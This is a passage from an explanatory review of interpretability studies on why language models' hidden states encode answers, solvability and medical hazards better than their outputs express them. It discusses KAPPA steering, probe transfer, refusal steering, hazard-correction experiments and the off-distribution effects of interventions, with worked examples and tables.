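KAPPA replaces h with a new state h′ whose prediction reading equals k, and keeps the change as small as possible. Any movement at right angles to u_pred would make the change longer without affecting p, so the shortest change lies along u_pred. Moving the state by c · u_pred raises p by c‖u_pred‖². Setting this equal to k − p gives

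h′ = h + [(k − p) / ‖u_pred‖²] u_pred

For example, let h be (2, −1), u_know be (1, 0) and u_pred be (0, 2), with both constants at zero. Then k is 2 and p is −2, as above. Adding the change, (4/4) · (0, 2), to h gives the new state (2, 1), whose prediction reading is 2. The model should now choose Canberra. If k and p had been equal, the state would have stayed the same.

The target can also be stronger than k itself. In the general form, the new prediction reading is

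w · k + β · sign(k)

Larger values of w or β push the model more strongly towards the option that the knowledge probe favours. When w is zero, the push depends on which option the probe favours but not on how confident the probe is.

The table gives accuracy on the two-choice questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. BBH contains mainly reasoning puzzles, MMLU contains exam questions, and ARC contains school science questions. For the LoRA row, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the same examples used to train the probes.

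| Method | Llama, BBH | Llama, MMLU | Llama, ARC | Qwen, BBH | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 50.9 | 63.6 | 74.1 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 91.9 |
| Fixed push | 50.1 | 63.3 | 74.2 | 71.0 | 81.6 | 92.0 |
| KAPPA at six layers | 70.8 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 83.3 | 93.5 |
| Knowledge probe alone | 72.8 | 68.4 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 94.0 |
| LoRA | 79.2 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 94.6 |

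KAPPA raised Llama's accuracy on the reasoning puzzles from about chance to 70.8%. A preference for one answer position is unlikely to explain this gain, because the researchers chose the prompt format that gave the most balanced answers and repeated the test with the options in different orders. On MMLU and ARC, where the questions depend more on facts, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points.

These gains show that writing a probe's prediction into the hidden state can make the model output it, but not that the model had already computed that answer. KAPPA makes the model choose the answer the probe predicts, so it can hardly do much better than the probe, which was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of puzzle. The probe may have learned to solve part of the puzzle using information that the model had computed but not yet combined.

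The transfer tests support this explanation. With probes trained on MMLU or ARC instead of BBH, KAPPA raised Llama's accuracy on BBH to only 52.5–54.9%. Probes trained on BBH slightly lowered its accuracy on MMLU and ARC. If the knowledge direction represented correctness in general, the gains should have carried over better.

### Facts and free answers

In the later version of the study, KAPPA also handles questions with three or four options, and k and p become lists with one number per option. The table gives accuracy for Qwen 2.5 7B on three groups of MMLU subjects and on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers.

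| Questions | Unchanged model | DoLa | KAPPA at six layers | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU humanities | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 62.5 |
| MMLU social sciences | 78.9 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| PubMedQA | 72.3 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 72.0 |

On three of the four sets, the knowledge probe was no more than 0.2 points better than the model, so there was almost nothing to correct. Either the model already used what these hidden states contained about the right option, or they contained more in a form that a linear probe can't read. Gekhman and colleagues found a larger gap between probes and outputs, but they scored free-form answers one at a time, using hidden states from after the model had read each answer.

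Park and colleagues also applied KAPPA while Llama-2 answered questions without answer options. Accuracy rose from 25.0% to 29.1%, while LoRA raised it to 36.0%. (The paper's introduction gives KAPPA's gain as 3.8% instead of 4.1 points.) In the later version, accuracy on free answers to TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. With 817 questions, the standard error of each score is at least 1.7 points, so a gain of 2.5 points is weak evidence on its own.

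It's also unclear why KAPPA should help with free answers. The probes in the first version learned to tell whether the first or the second option was right, and a free question has no options. Park and colleagues think that bringing the two readings together makes a model better at expressing its knowledge in general. Comparing KAPPA's changes with random ones of the same size would show whether the particular directions matter.

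Another result fits their explanation better. Llama-2 answered 201 of 1,759 questions (11.4%) correctly in its own words but chose the wrong option when the same question was multiple choice. KAPPA reduced this share to 5.1%. Here the model's free answers are evidence that it had the knowledge, though a few may have been lucky guesses.

To check for side effects, the researchers had GPT-5 compare responses to general requests. KAPPA won 51.2% of comparisons against the fixed push and 46.9% against LoRA. On writing tasks, it won only 35% against the fixed push. No comparison included the unchanged model, so these results can't measure how much KAPPA itself harmed the responses.

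### Information that the model does not use

In the Canberra example, the model's choice depended only on the second number in the hidden state. The first number favoured Canberra and a probe could read it, but changing it would have had no effect on the answer. The same can happen in a real model. If the next step multiplies the state by a matrix W, and v is a component for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

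and v disappears. Exact cancellation isn't necessary. Information about the right answer can reach the logits and still be too weak to change which token comes first.

Usama and Chang (2026) looked for this on a larger scale in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 problems to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The problems came in equal numbers from tests of mathematics, science, everyday reasoning and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They trained a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model's answer would be correct, then used it to make the same prediction for another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% when they shuffled the labels.

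However, always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe was only about three percentage points more accurate than that rule. It beat the rule in 78 of 91 pairs of models.

They then removed the information that the probe relied on. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the relevant part of the space, the new state is

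h′ = h − UUᵀh

In a two-number state with U = (1, 0), this would turn (2, −1) into (0, −1). Only 1.5% of answers changed, but the test used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved, so this was about one answer out of 70. In a larger test with 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed on average, ranging from 3% to 7% across eight models.

Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode information about correctness but use little of it to answer. The experiment has limited relevance to factual recall because the probe predicts whether the model will succeed, not what the right answer is. A state might carry the information that a question is hard without making any particular answer more likely. Removing that information shouldn't change the answer, especially on problems that are easy for most models. The models may also hold the same information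 in a part of the state that the linear probe missed.

Zeroing the output of a single attention head had a much larger effect, changing up to 63% of answers in the smallest Qwen model. This doesn't show that the head carried information about correctness, because zeroing a head disrupts many other computations.

### Knowing that a problem has no solution and saying so

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, applied the idea behind KAPPA to a model's choice between answering and declining to answer. They used 313 mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing information or adding a contradiction. One variant was to count the licence plates with two different letters followed by two different digits, with the added condition that the two letters must be the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170 despite the contradiction.

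The researchers trained a "knowledge" probe to predict whether the problem was solvable and a "verbalization" probe to predict whether the response treated it as solvable. On the licence plate response, the knowledge probe scored 0.72, predicting that the problem was unsolvable, and the verbalization probe scored −2.59, predicting that the response treated it as solvable.

Across seven models, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowledge probes and 0.83 to 0.94 for the verbalization probes. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65 (angles of 75 to 50 degrees). This is consistent with knowing and saying being partly separate, but probes trained on different labels usually have different directions anyway, and estimation errors would reduce the similarity further.

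Changing the prompt gives better evidence. Adding a hint that a problem might be unsolvable changed only the verbalization probe's prediction in 19–35% of cases and only the knowledge probe's in 7–18%. The two rates were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, but in the other models the hint mainly affected the representation of what the response would claim.

Xiros and colleagues then pushed the hidden states along each direction, and along a combination of the two, to make the models decline unsolvable problems. When they pushed at every token in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model also declined about 60–80% of the solvable problems at high strengths if the push included the verbalization direction, compared with about 1% before.

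They had more success when they pushed only at tokens where the knowledge probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable. Qwen3-4B then declined more of the unsolvable problems and few of the solvable ones. Results were similar for a larger Qwen model, except that pushing along the knowledge direction alone worked best. In Gemma 4 31B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same pushes changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on how often the models declined. Jayabahu's attempt to make Gemma-2-9B reveal a secret bit failed in a similar way.

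It isn't known how far this applies to facts. A model can work out from the prompt that a problem contains a contradiction, but it has to recall the capital of Australia from its weights. The closest evidence on facts comes from the informal experiment in which a probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, while Llama 3.1 8B declined only a quarter of the unanswerable ones. Pushing a model towards declining can at best turn a false answer into "I don't know", not into the correct answer, though this would make the model more truthful by TruthfulQA's definition.

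### Four kinds of correction in a medical test

A model that handles patients' messages has to recognise the dangerous ones. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested several corrections on 400 cases, 144 of which described a hazard. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

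A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The model's written answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. Basu and colleagues subtract this detection rate from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

The two figures measure different things. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards that the model flagged, and it takes no account of false alarms. A model that flagged every message would have a sensitivity of 100% and an AUROC of only 50%. To compare them properly, we can treat each answer as a score of 1 for "hazard" and 0 for "no hazard". With ties counting as half, the AUROC is then

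(sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = (0.451 + 0.844) / 2 = 0.65

where specificity is the share of harmless cases that the model left unflagged. The gap is then 0.98 against 0.65, or 33 points. In terms of accuracy, the probe was right in 96% of cases and the model in 70%.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers graded the answers. They counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so an answer that told staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider would count as a miss. With a better list of phrases, the model's measured sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

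The probe may also have relied on something other than medical knowledge. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that detected only whether a case was real or written for the study would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe reached 0.96 at layer 0, the earliest tested, where hidden states mostly reflect individual words. Basu and colleagues don't report its AUROC separately for real and physician-written cases, so it's unclear how much of its success came from the difference in style.

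They tried to correct the missed hazards in four ways:

- **Concept steering** used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers changed the values of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard.
- **Feature steering** used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features. Of the 3,695 features associated with hazards, the researchers set the top 20 to their average values in hazards that Qwen had caught.
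- **Activation patching** pushed Qwen's hidden states at layer 22 in the direction from the average missed hazard to the average caught one.
- **The separator vector**, which they based on inference-time intervention, was the same kind of push at layer 23.

The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many caught hazards it caused the model to miss. The results for Steerling-8B cover only the physicians' cases.

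| Method | Corrected | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, best of the fixed settings | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Same change to random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
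| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Concept steering did more harm than good and was no better than changing random concepts. Oddly, its best setting switched the hazard concepts off. More than 99.9% of concept values in this model were below 0.01, so the concepts probably had little influence on its answers.

Feature steering had no effect on any verdict, even at double strength. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The features may also have been poor, because the researchers trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases. About 1,455 features were active at each token, far more than such a network is supposed to use. Steering random features changed nothing either, so it would be worth checking whether the intervention altered the states at all.

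The separator vector worked best, with a net gain of 15 hazards at strength 10. The random direction at strength 5 led to a net loss of 6, so disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the gain, although there was no random control at strength 10. The researchers calculated the vector from the same hazards they tested it on, so it might do worse on new cases.

The results also cover only hazardous cases. A push that made the model recommend urgent care more often would correct some misses, but it could also cause false alarms on harmless messages. Since grading depended on particular phrases, a push might count as a correction just because it changed the wording from "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor". Switching to the better list of phrases alone moved a net 40 hazards from missed to caught, about twice as many as the separator vector corrected.

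Even so, the study gives reason to doubt that a readable signal makes the output easy to correct, though it doesn't show that correction is impossible. Neither successful push used the hazard probe's own direction, and neither used that probe to decide when to intervene, which Xiros and colleagues did with their knowledge probe. The separator vector's cosine similarity to the direction between hazardous and harmless cases was only 0.50. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person, which wouldn't require changing the model's states.

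### Pushing states outside their normal range

Even when steering corrects an answer, the model may not have reached it in its usual way, because an intervention can create hidden states that the model would never produce by itself (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*).

Combining parts of two natural hidden states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues measured three common types of intervention in real models, including adding an average difference between two groups, and found that all three moved the hidden states away from their natural distribution.

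Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, like the component v above. To show how it can mislead, the researchers built a tiny network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is zero for every natural input of either class. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The average difference between the classes is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first state of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit now has the value 0.5. The network's verdict changes to A, as intended, but only because of this unit, which plays no part in the network's normal recognition of class A. When the researchers moved the altered state back to the nearest point between natural A states, the unit fell silent and the verdict was no longer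 A.

An intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same push produced class A in some contexts and a third class, C, in others where C would not normally have been the answer. A test using only the first kind of context would have missed this.

The activation of silent units appeared only in these constructed networks, so we don't know how often it occurs in language models. But the methods in this section carry this kind of risk. The separator vector is an average difference like the one in the tiny network, and it worked well only at high strength. KAPPA starts from the smallest change that would align the two readings, but the later version used a multiplier of 30 when it changed a single layer. If this multiplier applies to the knowledge reading, as w does in the first version, the resulting change is usually far from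 the smallest possible.

A user who only wants correct answers may accept an intervention that works through an unusual internal mechanism, if the corrections hold up across contexts. The mechanism matters more to the claim that the model already knew the answer and the intervention only helped it output that answer, because the intervention might have produced the answer without using that knowledge.

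Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding a penalty for moving far from natural states that have the intended properties. In a language model of about 7 billion parameters, a small penalty kept the altered states closer to normal without making the intervention less accurate. In a small artificial network, interventions that stayed closer to natural states also worked better on classes left out of training. They caution that staying closer to natural states lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.
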